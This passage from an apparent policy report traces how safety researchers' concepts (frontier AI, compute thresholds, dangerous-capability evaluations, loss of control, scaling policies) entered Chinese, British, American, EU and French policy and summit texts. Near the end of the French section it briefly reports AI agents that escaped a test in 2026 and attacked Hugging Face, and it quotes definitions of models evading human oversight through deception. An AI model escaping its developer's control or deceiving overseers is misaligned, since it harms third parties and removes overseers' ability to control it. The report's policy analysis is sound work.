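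The association did later have a role at home. In July 2025, it convened a session in Shanghai where seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, updated their December 2024 commitments to test their models before release. They added a promise to assess misuse "in frontier fields", and five more companies signed.

### Persuasion, diplomacy or doctrine

The scientists may have persuaded China's leaders that advanced AI could be catastrophic. The leaders may instead have found the scientists useful as representatives abroad, or may have extended an existing security doctrine to AI with little help from anyone.

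The phrase about human control is the clearest sign that scientists persuaded the government, because it passed from Xue's committee to Xi's initiative. But the Communist Party had little need of scientists' advice to want to stay in control. The timing of emergency planning is also weak evidence of persuasion. The scientists publicly asked for emergency preparedness in September 2024, and the government added AI to its emergency plan five months later, but the plenum had already placed AI alongside disaster response in July. Their statement came too late to explain the plenum's decision, though Yao or Xue could have made the case privately before then.

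Framework 2.0 is better evidence that scientists persuaded policymakers. A security ministry would worry about terrorists and hackers without scientists' advice, but it would be less likely to think of circuit breakers for an AI system that its operators could no longer direct. Somebody familiar with safety research probably contributed that idea. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* concludes that many academic discussions had limited influence on actual policymaking. Scientists could still have influenced the framework, since it is not binding.

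Diplomacy best explains why the association was created. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) describes it as a way for China to take part in international discussions after other countries had left it out of their network of safety institutes. Diplomacy explains much less about the emergency plan, which is for Chinese officials, or about Framework 2.0, which the regulator released at a domestic cybersecurity event even though the UN General Assembly was meeting the following week.

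Existing doctrine explains where AI appears in the party's documents and much of the vocabulary, but not why the framework's drafters chose loss of control over other fears about AI. The study guide places AI within Xi's Overall National Security Outlook, which treats many areas of policy as matters of security. Helen Toner of CSET, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, found the readout of the April 2025 session notable mainly for its consistency with earlier party messages. But the same guide also counts culture, the deep sea and the polar regions as parts of national security, so the doctrine could accommodate almost any fear about AI.

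The likeliest account combines all three. Doctrine gave AI risk a place in the party's plans, diplomacy gave the scientists an organisation, and the scientists supplied some of the technical content. Better evidence could change that judgement:

- **Internal papers.** A memo from Yao or Xue, dated before the plenum and followed by a change in its draft, would support persuasion. A draft clause that predated any such advice would support doctrine.
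- **Texts for different readers.** If warnings about loss of control were consistently weaker in Chinese than in English, diplomacy would be the better explanation. The launch document shows some of this, but Framework 2.0 contains such warnings in both languages.
- **A costly decision.** Delaying an important Chinese model because people might lose control of it would be strong evidence of persuasion. A government interested only in its image abroad would avoid the cost, and one following its old doctrine would be likelier to act over political content.

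No decision of the third kind was publicly known by December 2026.

### Beijing and Washington

Chinese experts became more visible as American experts were losing access to policymakers. The China AI Safety and Development Association appeared in February 2025, weeks after Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. China sent a vice-premier to that month's AI summit in Paris, while Digital Watch's *China looks to build consensus on AI at Global Summit* relayed reports that the American delegation would include no technical staff from the US AI Safety Institute. In June, the US Commerce Department did not include loss of control among the risks it named for CAISI, the institute's successor. Three months later TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, made preventing loss of control a governance principle.

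In September 2024, before Trump's election, Zeng showed a slide at the UN about a Chinese safety network, so American withdrawal can't have started this. The withdrawal may have made the scientists more useful to Beijing, which could now present itself as the responsible power without giving up much.

But the experts had mostly gained recognition in Beijing, and China's association had no testing programme like CAISI's. Companies' access was growing too. Soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, met Xi and the premier, and officials put more emphasis on using AI for growth. Party advisers often repeat that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". The Chinese word for "security", *anquan*, also means "safety", which makes the saying an argument against slowing down for safety's sake.

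Washington became interested again in the spring of 2026. Trump met Xi in Beijing in May, and ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* credited Claude Mythos with putting AI safety back on the two countries' agenda. In July *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) recommended "AI safety in parallel", which Sheehan considered modest but vital. In September the two governments agreed to open a dialogue on AI, and Chinese scientists who had spent years talking to Western colleagues were well placed to advise on it. Their requests at home were still more basic, and in June 2026 Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Chinese universities, were asking regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks and to make developers decide in advance what to do if a model failed them.

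## How safety researchers' terms entered government texts

A government can use researchers' words without adopting their ideas. The warning in China's Framework 2.0 about "loss of control" over knowledge of weapons, for example, concerned terrorists, not runaway AI. Conceptual migration is the movement of a term from a research community into official texts, and it comes in three grades:

1. **Borrowing.** Officials use the word, perhaps in another sense.
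2. **Keeping the meaning.** Officials use the word as the researchers do, closely enough that both would run the same test or take the same measurement.
3. **Creating a duty.** A company or agency has to do something because the term applies to it.

Even when a term creates a duty, its use shows only that officials adopted the term, because they might have imposed the same duty in other words. The more unusual a shared term is, the stronger the evidence of where it came from. Teachers similarly detect copying from identical mistakes and odd phrases, since any pupil can reach the right answer alone.

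### Frontier AI

People have long called the best available technology "the frontier". In July 2023 Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, turned the word into a category for regulators. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience presented the paper in Downing Street. The paper's 24 authors defined frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They chose "could" because safety rules would have to apply before anyone knew whether a model was dangerous. They left out narrow models, such as one built to find toxic molecules, which they thought more targeted rules should cover. They also conceded that their definition was too imprecise for regulation.

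By October the British government was defining frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that can do a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. This definition dropped the researchers' condition about danger, so it includes a harmless model that tops the rankings, which the researchers' definition excludes. A model that could help someone make a pathogen no longer counts under the British definition once better models appear, though it still counts under the researchers' definition.

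Britain had borrowed the term, changed its meaning and attached no duty to it. The new wording suited a summit because ministers could agree which models were most advanced without agreeing that they were dangerous. GO-Science (2023), the government's science office, called this wording "the government's chosen definition", and companies used nearly the same words in Seoul the following May.

The word "frontier" may also have reached officials through industry. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in the same month as the paper. The word's meaning has kept widening since. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) extends it to agents and robots built on leading models, and sets no fixed limit on training computation.

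### Compute thresholds

In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, published estimates showing that the computation used in the largest training runs was doubling every few months. Computation is a rough guide to what a model can do, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. Anderljung and colleagues suggested using computation as an initial way to find models that might be dangerous, but warned that better data and algorithms could produce a leading model with less of it. In September 2023 Alstott gave senators a figure of 10^26 operations. Biden's order imposed duties above the same figure in October, and in December EU negotiators agreed to impose duties above 10^25.

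The table applies them to four models. The figures for Meta's Llama models are the published number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens and by six. OpenAI and xAI did not disclose theirs, so the figures for their models are outside estimates.

| Model | Training computation | Above 10^25 (EU) | Above 10^26 (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | about 2 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
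| Llama 2 70B, July 2023 | 8 × 10^23 | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 4 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Grok 3, February 2025 | about 4 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

In 2023 the EU's threshold covered GPT-4 and very little else, while the American threshold was about five times the computing power used to train GPT-4 and covered no released model. The American threshold was ten times the EU's, a gap that a developer could close by making both the model and its training data about 3.2 times larger (3.2 × 3.2 ≈ 10). The research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing power used in the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year, a rate that produces a tenfold increase in about a year and a half. The choice of threshold therefore mostly determined when the duties would begin to matter. The American duties hardly mattered, because Trump revoked the order four weeks before xAI released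 Grok 3.

Because the EU's computation threshold is fixed, it covers more models every year, including many that are no longer near the frontier. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) argues that capability thresholds are a better proxy for risk than computation thresholds. That is probably right, but an official can ask about computation before a training run, whereas someone, usually the company, has to test capability afterwards.

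### Dangerous-capability evaluations

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something seriously harmful, even if its developer did not intend it. ARC Evals, later renamed METR, used the phrase "autonomous replication and adaptation" for the self-copying abilities it tested.

That phrase is unusual enough to trace. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) used it on 26 September 2023. A month later the UK government used it in its list of safety practices to describe a model's ability to copy itself and run on other computers. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU used it in a statement in Seoul in May 2024, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

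Governments had no older term for this kind of testing, and ordinary security work would not have suggested it. The British paper kept the researchers' meaning, including their distinction between what a model can do and whether it tends to use its abilities in ways that neither users nor developers want. The EU later made such testing compulsory for the most powerful models.

### Loss of control

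The fear of losing control of machines long predates the 2023 Bletchley summit. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in the 1960s about machines that improve themselves, and Nick Bostrom devoted much of *Superintelligence* to what he called the control problem. But "loss of control" is also ordinary English, so its appearance in the summit's papers is weak evidence that officials took it from safety researchers.

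The wording of Biden's order is much better evidence. In July 2023 Anderljung and colleagues gave four examples of dangerous capabilities: helping non-experts make weapons, producing personalised disinformation, powerful hacking, and "evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation". The order, issued in October, gave three examples, the last of which was "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The phrases are so similar that whoever drafted the order's definition had almost certainly read the paper or worked from a common source.

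The drafters also chose to drop disinformation, the example most likely to bring accusations of censorship. The definition helped determine which companies had to report to the government, so the researchers' wording contributed to a legal duty that lasted nearly 15 months. The White House might have imposed such a duty anyway.

### Why "red-teaming" proves little

During the Cold War, American military planners used red teams to play the Soviet side in exercises. Computer security specialists later used the term for people hired to break into a client's systems, and AI companies took it from them. When "red-teaming" appeared in Biden's order and the British papers, defence and intelligence officials had known the word for decades.

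The meaning of "red-teaming" in AI is also too broad to tie the term to one group of experts. The definition in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covers "harmful or discriminatory outputs" as well as misuse, so it fit the concerns of ethics scholars as much as those of people who feared catastrophe. The UK government was more precise. It distinguished red-teaming, in which testers take an adversary's point of view, from evaluations that produce repeatable measurements.

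The behavior a red-team test looks for is better evidence of the test's origin than the term "red-team" is. Security engineers would red-team a model to see whether it leaks data, and ethics scholars to see whether it produces racist answers. A government that red-teams a model for self-replication has probably been listening to catastrophic-risk experts.

### From company policies to the Seoul commitments

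Safety researchers also gave governments a whole procedure, the scaling policy. In such a policy, an AI company promises that if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, the company will not release the model or build a stronger one until certain protections are in place. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025), Chris Painter of METR dates the idea to early 2023 and names Christiano among the advisers. Anthropic adopted such a policy on 19 September. The policy's most notable promise, described in Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, was to pause training or delay release whenever models advanced beyond the company's ability to follow its own safety procedures.

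The British government took up the idea within weeks. Donelan asked companies to publish their safety policies, and they did so on 27 October, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The same day, the government published its own list of nine safety processes, with "responsible capability scaling" first. It included most of what METR had asked for, such as limits set in advance, protections for each level of risk, readiness to pause and outside checks. But the government stressed that it was not recommending any particular combination.

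METR had designed scaling policies as a first step for companies and expected that voluntary promises would not be enough. On 26 October it reworded its page because readers worried that it seemed to be offering a substitute for regulation. The same day, Sunak promised not to rush to regulate. The two events may not be connected, but the readers had seen that a government could use scaling policies in place of regulation.

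Britain and South Korea co-hosted the next summit, in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, including Zhipu from China. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) says that the commitments drew inspiration from the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. By the Paris summit in February 2025, each company was to publish a framework for severe risks, and it promised to:

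- assess risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training;
- set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable;
- explain how it would stay below them and what it would do if a model crossed one;
- refuse to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below the threshold;
- assign staff and resources to this work, and report on it publicly.

The promise not to develop a model was remarkable for competing companies. But each company could choose its own thresholds, and the text doesn't mention biological weapons or loss of control.

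Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to 20. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists frameworks from 12 of them. Of the other eight, six had published nothing, including Mistral and all three Chinese signatories, while IBM and Samsung had published other kinds of documents. Just after the deadline, the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, judged the original 16 against every part of the promise. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, reports that the group found six companies had complied, four had partly complied and six had fallen short. The Midas Project counted Meta and xAI among those that had not fully complied, although both are on METR's list, so a company could publish a framework without fully keeping the promise.

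The frameworks were often weak. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the 12 against risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, though the researchers said this may be natural in such a young field. Many commitments were so vague that outsiders could not predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept its word. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) adds that it was often unclear whether companies followed their own frameworks, though Anthropic and G42, an Emirati company, had promised outside reviews. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) gave failing grades to two signatories, xAI and Mistral.

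Companies could also rewrite their policies if they explained the changes publicly. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) notes a provision that lets Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without those safeguards. Version 3.0, in February 2026, went further and dropped the company's promise to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026).

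METR had foreseen in 2023 that a company might have to continue because of reckless competitors, but wanted the company to say openly that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic's change is hard to reconcile with the commitments it signed in Seoul, which made no exception for competition. Those commitments had turned the researchers' procedure into an international promise, but only the EU, through its Code of Practice, gave a regulator the power to check compliance with something similar.

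### The terms in five texts

The table follows six terms from Bletchley to Washington. The Seoul column covers both the companies' commitments and the ministers' statement.

| Term | Bletchley, Nov 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, Feb 2025 | EU Code, July 2025 | US AI Action Plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI | Yes | Yes | No | "General-purpose AI models with systemic risk" | Yes |
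| Compute threshold | No | No | No | 10^25, set by the AI Act | No |
| Capability evaluations | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, for national security risks |
| Loss of control | "Issues of control" | Evading "human oversight" | No | Yes | Research on controlling models |
| Red-teaming | "Safety testing" | Yes | No | Yes | Hackathons to find flaws |
| Catastrophic harm | Yes | "Severe risks" | No | "Systemic risk" | National security risks |

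None of the six appears in the Paris statement. Ministers in Seoul had aimed to develop proposals for shared risk thresholds in time for Paris, according to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, but the statement contains no thresholds.

Five months later, the American plan brought back "frontier" and capability evaluations as matters of national security, much as AISI had kept its tests under a new name. They returned most easily where they concerned weapons and hacking, which security agencies already worried about. The EU's code kept the term "loss of control", while the American plan mentioned control only as a subject for research. Only the EU kept compute thresholds. "Catastrophic" survived least, and was replaced by "severe", "systemic" and "national security", which are easier terms for governments to agree to.

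### Studies of risk narratives

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) examines the stories about AI in which such terms appear. It compares manifestos from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which fears extinction; the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants faster development; and DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, which studies present harms. The comparison covers the future each text describes, who would gain or lose, how the text portrays science and technology, and how much power people have to change course. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that each story narrows the policies that seem possible. MIRI's points towards central control, for example, and Andreessen's towards no regulation.

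This method cannot show that a story entered policy, because none of the three texts is a government document. One manifesto is also a small sample of a whole camp's views. MIRI wants to halt or strictly limit AI development, while many of the experts governments hired were designing tests. The authors acknowledge that they offer a snapshot. They also describe the EU AI Act as addressing present harms rather than speculative risks, but overlook its rules for the most powerful models.

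Bakiner (2023) read 302 responses to the draft AI Act and found that different groups framed the problem in conflicting ways and often disagreed with lawmakers. The responses don't show which requests lawmakers accepted. Bareis and Katzenbach (2022) compared policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, and found that all four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Because governments were already writing dramatically about AI before ChatGPT, a dramatic tone in 2023 is poor evidence that catastrophic-risk experts had persuaded them. Following one unusual phrase through dated drafts would be a better test, but most governments do not publish their drafts.

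## Counter-expertise: France's AI commission and the Paris summit

A government that rejects the advice of one group of experts may be following equally recognised experts who recommend the opposite policy. Such counter-expertise differs from lobbying, where a company asks for what suits it, and from politicians acting without any expert's support. For example, a minister follows counter-expertise if he drops a licensing plan because a respected economist convinces him that licences would cost more than they save, but gives in to lobbying if he drops it because an investor threatens to leave. When experts disagree in this way, a minister has to decide which of them to believe.

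Yann LeCun was both a rival expert and an interested party. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, and he thinks their fear of losing control of AI is badly mistaken. In 2023 he was also chief AI scientist at Meta, which published the weights of its models and did not want governments to restrict this. Meta's strategy can't explain his opinion, because he argued publicly in 2019, four years before Meta released its first Llama model, that machines would have no drive to dominate people. The strategy may help to explain why he got so many chances to express that opinion.

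### Who sat on the commission

Élisabeth Borne, the French prime minister, set up a committee on generative AI, soon known as the AI commission, on 19 September 2023. She had promised it three weeks earlier at the annual gathering of France's main employers' federation. Hôtel de Matignon's *La Première ministre, Élisabeth Borne, a installé le premier comité de l’intelligence* (2023), a press release from her office, described mastering algorithms as part of a battle for sovereignty and gave the members six months to produce proposals. Sunak's summit at Bletchley was six weeks away. Both governments were reacting to ChatGPT, but France asked its experts how to be among the leaders in the technology, whereas Britain had asked how dangerous it was.

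The chairs were Anne Bouverot, a former head of the mobile phone industry's trade association who chaired the board of the École normale supérieure, and Philippe Aghion, an economist who won a Nobel prize in 2025 for his work on innovation. The other thirteen members included a trade unionist, a law professor and three people from research or digital policy with no obvious commercial interest. But the press release lists five members with company posts: LeCun, Joëlle Barral of Google, Arthur Mensch of Mistral, Bernard Charlès of the software firm Dassault Systèmes and Nozha Boujemaa of the sports retailer Decathlon. It describes Cédric O as a consultant and former minister but omits his stake in Mistral.

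None of the commission's fifteen members was known mainly for work on catastrophic risk. They wrote that they had worked independently of the government and parliament, but did not claim independence from companies. Still, the commission was not a front for industry. Aghion had worked on growth theory for decades, and Gaël Varoquaux was a computer scientist known for widely used open-source software. Because the members were recognised experts whose advice happened to suit French industry, they were far more useful to the government than lobbyists would have been.

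### What it recommended

The French Artificial Intelligence Commission held about 600 hearings and gave its 25 recommendations to President Macron in March 2024. The plan in its report, *AI* (2024), would cost €27 billion over five years, or about 0.3% of public spending. The table lists some of the largest items and the two closest to safety researchers' concerns.

| Purpose | Cost over five years |
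|---|---|
| A European industry for AI chips | €7.7 billion |
| Digital tools for public services | €5.5 billion |
| Investment in digital companies | €3.6 billion |
| Health data and care | €3 billion |
| AI in French businesses | €2.6 billion |
| Founding world governance of AI | €300 million |
| Public and private capacity to evaluate AI systems | €15 million |

Evaluation would get about one euro in every 1,800. Britain had already given its taskforce £100 million.

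Some proposals cost the state little. The commission wanted to have the French data protection authority promote innovation as well as privacy, and to free AI researchers from much of their paperwork. It also proposed a €10 billion investment fund combining private and public money.

The commission proposed a World AI Organization that would set binding standards for AI systems and review the science, as the IPCC does for climate. Governments would share power in it with companies and researchers. This went well beyond the Bletchley Declaration, which was not binding. The commission disagreed with the catastrophic-risk experts about which dangers deserved attention, not about whether AI should have rules.

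### Extinction, trains and electricity

In one chapter of its report, the French Artificial Intelligence Commission considered whether people should be afraid of AI and concluded that they should not. It wrote that today's systems would not end humanity, and that the prospect of AI surpassing people at everything was hypothetical and "cannot constitute the alpha and omega of our approach to AI". It compared fears of AI with old fears that fast trains would blind their passengers, but conceded that railways did cause serious accidents and that governments had to respond.

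The commission's account of the other side was careless. It described a declaration on extinction risk by "60 AI experts and world-famous personalities". This was evidently the Center for AI Safety's statement, but the footnote cites the pause letter, and both had far more than 60 signatories. The commission also wrote that generative AI did not seem to make physical, chemical or biological weapons easier to produce than an online search did. Its source was RAND's experiment, which tested only plans for biological attacks and used only 2023 models.

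The members still took some future dangers seriously. Their chart of systemic risks includes "critical emergent behavior", and they wanted France to be able to evaluate the most advanced systems to anticipate new risks. They expected machines to gradually overtake people in more and more areas. The bad outcomes they described were manipulated voters, displaced workers and a few companies taking most of the wealth, but not people losing control of the machines. The French public may have been more worried than the members, since a survey cited in the report found that 68% thought AI development should pause.

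### The economic argument and the replies to it

The commission began by claiming that AI makes workers more productive. It relied on an American study in which customer service staff handled more queries with an AI assistant, and on French data showing that companies adopting AI hired more people. Safety researchers mostly agree, and some expect much larger gains. The commission also thought AI might speed up the discovery of new ideas and so raise growth permanently. AI that could do this might also speed up AI research, and many safety researchers expect AI to become hardest to control at that point.

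To estimate the gains, the commission assumed that AI would raise annual productivity growth by as much as earlier technologies had. It used 0.8 percentage points, based on the digital boom in America around 2000, and 1.3, based on electricity in 1920s Europe. Over ten years, these rates compound to about 8% and 14% of output. In an economy of roughly €3 trillion, that gives approximately the commission's range of €250 billion to €420 billion in extra annual output by 2034. A safety researcher can accept this arithmetic and still reject the comparison as a guide to danger, because an AI system, unlike a dynamo, might deceive the engineers who inspect it.

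The members also argued that most of the gains go to countries that master a technology. Wealth per head grew by 29% in the United States between 2001 and 2022 but only 14% in France, and they attributed much of the gap to digital technology. They cited imperial China, which turned away from foreign trade and was ten times poorer per head than Britain by 1900. The usual reply is that when every country reasons like this, each hurries for fear of the others and none feels able to be careful. The commission's own evidence suggests that a country can master AI without building frontier models. It reported that Scandinavian companies had adopted AI faster than French ones, although Scandinavia had no rival to OpenAI.

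The commission concluded from the cost of falling behind that France should invest heavily and keep its precautions proportionate. This is the weakest step in its argument if the precautions are those that safety researchers wanted. Anderljung and colleagues had proposed duties for only the most capable models, which would have left a French insurer free to use ordinary ones. The estimate of up to €420 billion compares an economy that adopts AI with one that doesn't. It doesn't measure the cost relevant to this dispute, which is the growth France would lose if a handful of models had to pass tests before release.

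The argument also depends on danger arriving slowly enough for governments to respond, but Bengio's international report said a sudden improvement might leave them no time. The commission was right about the AI of March 2024, but it tied the existential threat to machines that surpass people at all tasks. The agents that escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face in 2026 acted outside their developer's control even though they could not do everything people can.

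France had a good answer to the safety researchers. The most powerful models were American, so French restraint would have hurt French companies and made the world only slightly safer. A country in that position has reason to prefer international rules to national ones, and the World AI Organization was at least a proposal for international rules.

### From the report to the summit

Macron made Bouverot his special envoy for the summit France would host on 10 and 11 February 2025. The name changed from AI Safety Summit to AI Action Summit, and she organised the agenda around five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. The commission's report had suggested four subjects for the summit: the common good, an open ecosystem, the future of work, and safe and secure AI. Martin Tisné, who had sat on the commission, led the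 public-interest theme, and Guillaume Poupard, a former head of France's cybersecurity agency, led the one on trust.

The table compares the commission's international and industrial proposals with what came out of the summit.

| The commission's proposal, March 2024 | Outcome in Paris, February 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A World AI Organization with binding standards | Support for a UN scientific panel and dialogue, neither with power to bind | Dropped |
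| An international fund for public-interest AI, with about €500 million a year | Current AI, a foundation with $400 million at the start and a target of $2.5 billion over five years | Adopted, if it raises the money |
| Large investors in computing power give 1% of it to developing countries | General promises to narrow digital divides | Mostly dropped |
| An international project on AI and work | A network of observatories on jobs | Adopted |
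| Private computing centres in France | €109 billion of announced investment | Exceeded |
| Common methods for evaluating AI systems | No common method in the leaders' statement | Dropped |

The fund is the best evidence of influence. Current AI's target works out at $500 million a year, almost exactly the commission's figure. Tisné helped propose the fund, led the work on it for the summit and then chaired the new foundation. A government that wanted only data centres would have had little reason to create the fund.

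The investment is much weaker evidence. The €109 billion that Macron announced on the eve of the summit was four times the cost of the commission's whole plan. Much of it was for data centres, and the largest pledge, of €30 billion to €50 billion, came from the United Arab Emirates. Macron told the summit audience that France had plenty of nuclear electricity and that investors need only "plug, baby, plug". He had been courting foreign investors for years, and his government's AI strategy had already turned to business. According to France's public audit office, the second phase of that strategy aimed mainly to spread AI through the economy (Cour des comptes, 2025). That phase was announced at the end of 2021, almost two years before Borne chose the commission's members. Macron announced a third phase at the summit.

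François Bayrou, prime minister by then, was just as keen to compete. In *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), a government strategy document from the Comité interministériel de l'intelligence artificielle, he called the Chinese company DeepSeek a meteorite and wrote that France and Europe could not let themselves fall behind. Counter-expertise in France therefore mostly gave authority and detail to a policy the government already had, much as safety advice had suited Sunak's wish to lead.

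### Who came, and what they discussed

Participants came from more than 100 countries, compared with 28 at Bletchley. Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, co-chaired the meeting. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attended, as did unions, charities and researchers who study AI's present harms.

Experts on catastrophic risk were still invited, but their subject had become a minor part of the programme. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a new group led by Stuart Russell, held its first conference at the OECD's Paris headquarters in the days before the summit, with Bengio among the speakers. Bengio's team published the full version of the international safety report twelve days before the summit opened, but the leaders' final statement didn't mention it.

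That statement, on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, set out priorities such as wider access, open and trustworthy systems, less concentrated markets, good jobs and less environmental harm. In its single paragraph on trust and safety, governments praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments companies had made there. They promised to keep working on transparency and on risks to the integrity of information, but did not promise any follow-up on dangerous models. About 60 countries signed, including China and India.

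### Vance's speech and the refusals to sign

J.D. Vance, the American vice-president, gave his first major speech abroad at the summit. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He warned Europeans that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and criticised their rules on online content and data protection. He promised to keep American AI free of ideological bias, and cautioned other countries against buying technology from authoritarian governments.

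He made one argument that deserved an answer, which was that governments should ask whether safety rules requested by a large established company would benefit the public or the company. LeCun and other critics of licensing had long argued this, and Altman's request for licences in 2023 had made it easy to believe. But big companies' support for a rule does not show that it is bad, and by 2025 most of them had stopped asking for licences.

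The United States did not sign the statement and published no detailed explanation. Vance's speech suggests that it probably objected to international rules on American companies and to language about inclusion, which his government was then removing from its own policies.

Britain also refused to sign, but its stated objection was that the text was too weak. A government spokesman said that Britain agreed with much of the statement, but that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not adequately address the harder questions of national security. He denied that Britain was following Washington, and Britain did sign agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity in Paris. The explanation is consistent with AISI's work. It was also convenient for a government that wanted good relations with Trump, and if the text's weakness on security had been the only problem, Britain could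 have signed and published its reservations.

Three of the best-known people worried about catastrophic risk were openly disappointed. Bengio said the science showed major risks on a time horizon that required leaders to take them much more seriously, and that the summit had missed the opportunity to do so. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, had already urged governments not to sign a leaked draft, which he saw as a retreat from Bletchley. Amodei also called the summit a "missed opportunity". He expected AI systems to amount to a new country of highly intelligent people by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030, and wanted governments to make companies disclose how they manage the risks.

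Amodei's complaint differed slightly from Bengio's. He wanted faster action on security, but he also wanted democracies to stay ahead of China, a goal that a government could cite as a reason to speed up AI development. He was the only one of the three who ran a company that would profit if it did.

### Was Bletchley too narrow?

The organisers had a serious case for a different kind of summit. The French Artificial Intelligence Commission had complained that existential risk dominated Sunak's meeting, although France had tried to discuss AI's benefits too. It counted about fifty international initiatives on AI and judged that none had the resources or legitimacy to govern the technology. A meeting of 28 countries about a few American models offered little to African governments that lacked computing power or to translators who were losing their jobs. The commission also considered the concentration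 of AI in a few hands a systemic risk, which testing models for dangerous abilities would not address.

O'Donovan and colleagues' survey gives the organisers some support. It found that AI researchers' main worries included misuse, misinformation and jobs, so a summit that represented those worries would have spent much of its time on these issues.

The Paris summit could have kept its wider agenda without leaving out catastrophic risk. The Bletchley Declaration covered bias and privacy alongside severe harm. The Paris statement included gender equality, linguistic diversity and consumer protection, and could have added a sentence on the findings of a report that France itself had backed without dropping any of them. The organisers evidently considered the subject less urgent than the catastrophic-risk experts did, and after Bletchley they may also have thought it bad for investment.

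The rival experts kept their access afterwards. Parliament's scientific office had questioned Bouverot and Aghion within two weeks of their report, and the foreign affairs committee later held a round table, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Table ronde, ouverte à la presse, sur le sommet de Paris*. Its other two speakers came from Google France and the foreign ministry. Bouverot and Poupard then became co-chairs of a government advisory council, the Conseil de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique. Its members include Antonin Bergeaud, the economist who estimated for the commission how exposed French jobs were to AI. No comparable French body gave safety researchers a permanent place.

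### What France kept

France continued to support the testing of dangerous models. In November 2024 it joined the US-led international network of AI safety institutes. On 31 January 2025, ten days before the summit, it announced its own institute for the evaluation and security of AI, INESIA. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat runs the institute with the economy ministry. INESIA brings together the cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national measurement laboratory and a government unit that studies digital platforms.

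INESIA has no legal identity of its own and relies mainly on staff these bodies already employed. The commission had recommended a similar approach to enforcing the EU's AI Act. It opposed giving the whole job to a single French "AI Safety Office" and preferred existing authorities with shared technical support. INESIA's design is cheap and uses real expertise, but it gives nobody the prominence that Hogarth had in London, and no outside scientist became the government's public voice on frontier risk.

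France also remained bound by the AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models it had tried to weaken, and remained a signatory to the Bletchley Declaration. At the Paris summit it launched a separate declaration on keeping humans in control of weapons that use AI, so French diplomats still accepted the word "control" in a military context.

### The 2026 summit in India

India held the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Its organisers chose people, planet and progress as guiding principles and divided the work into seven areas, including safe and trusted AI, skills, science, access to computing power and economic development. The agenda was close to the one in Paris, but gave more weight to countries that wanted to use AI and could not afford to build it.

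More than 80 countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration, this time including the United States and Britain. The text called for secure and trustworthy AI and relied on voluntary measures by industry. It did not mention loss of control or catastrophic harm, although Bengio's second report had come out two weeks earlier. Leading AI companies made new promises to publish statistics on how people use AI and to test models in more languages, but not to limit risk as in the Seoul commitments.

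Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States could still sign the declaration because nothing in it required governments to restrict AI models.

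## Why access narrowed: the competing explanations

Catastrophic-risk experts lost access mainly in Washington. France had given them little access to begin with, and Britain had moved them from the prime minister's circle into an institute. The EU gave them more official roles in 2025 than in 2023, and China gave them more recognition. A cause that affected all five governments equally can't explain this pattern by itself.

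Commentators have offered six explanations, and each implies a time and place where access should have fallen:

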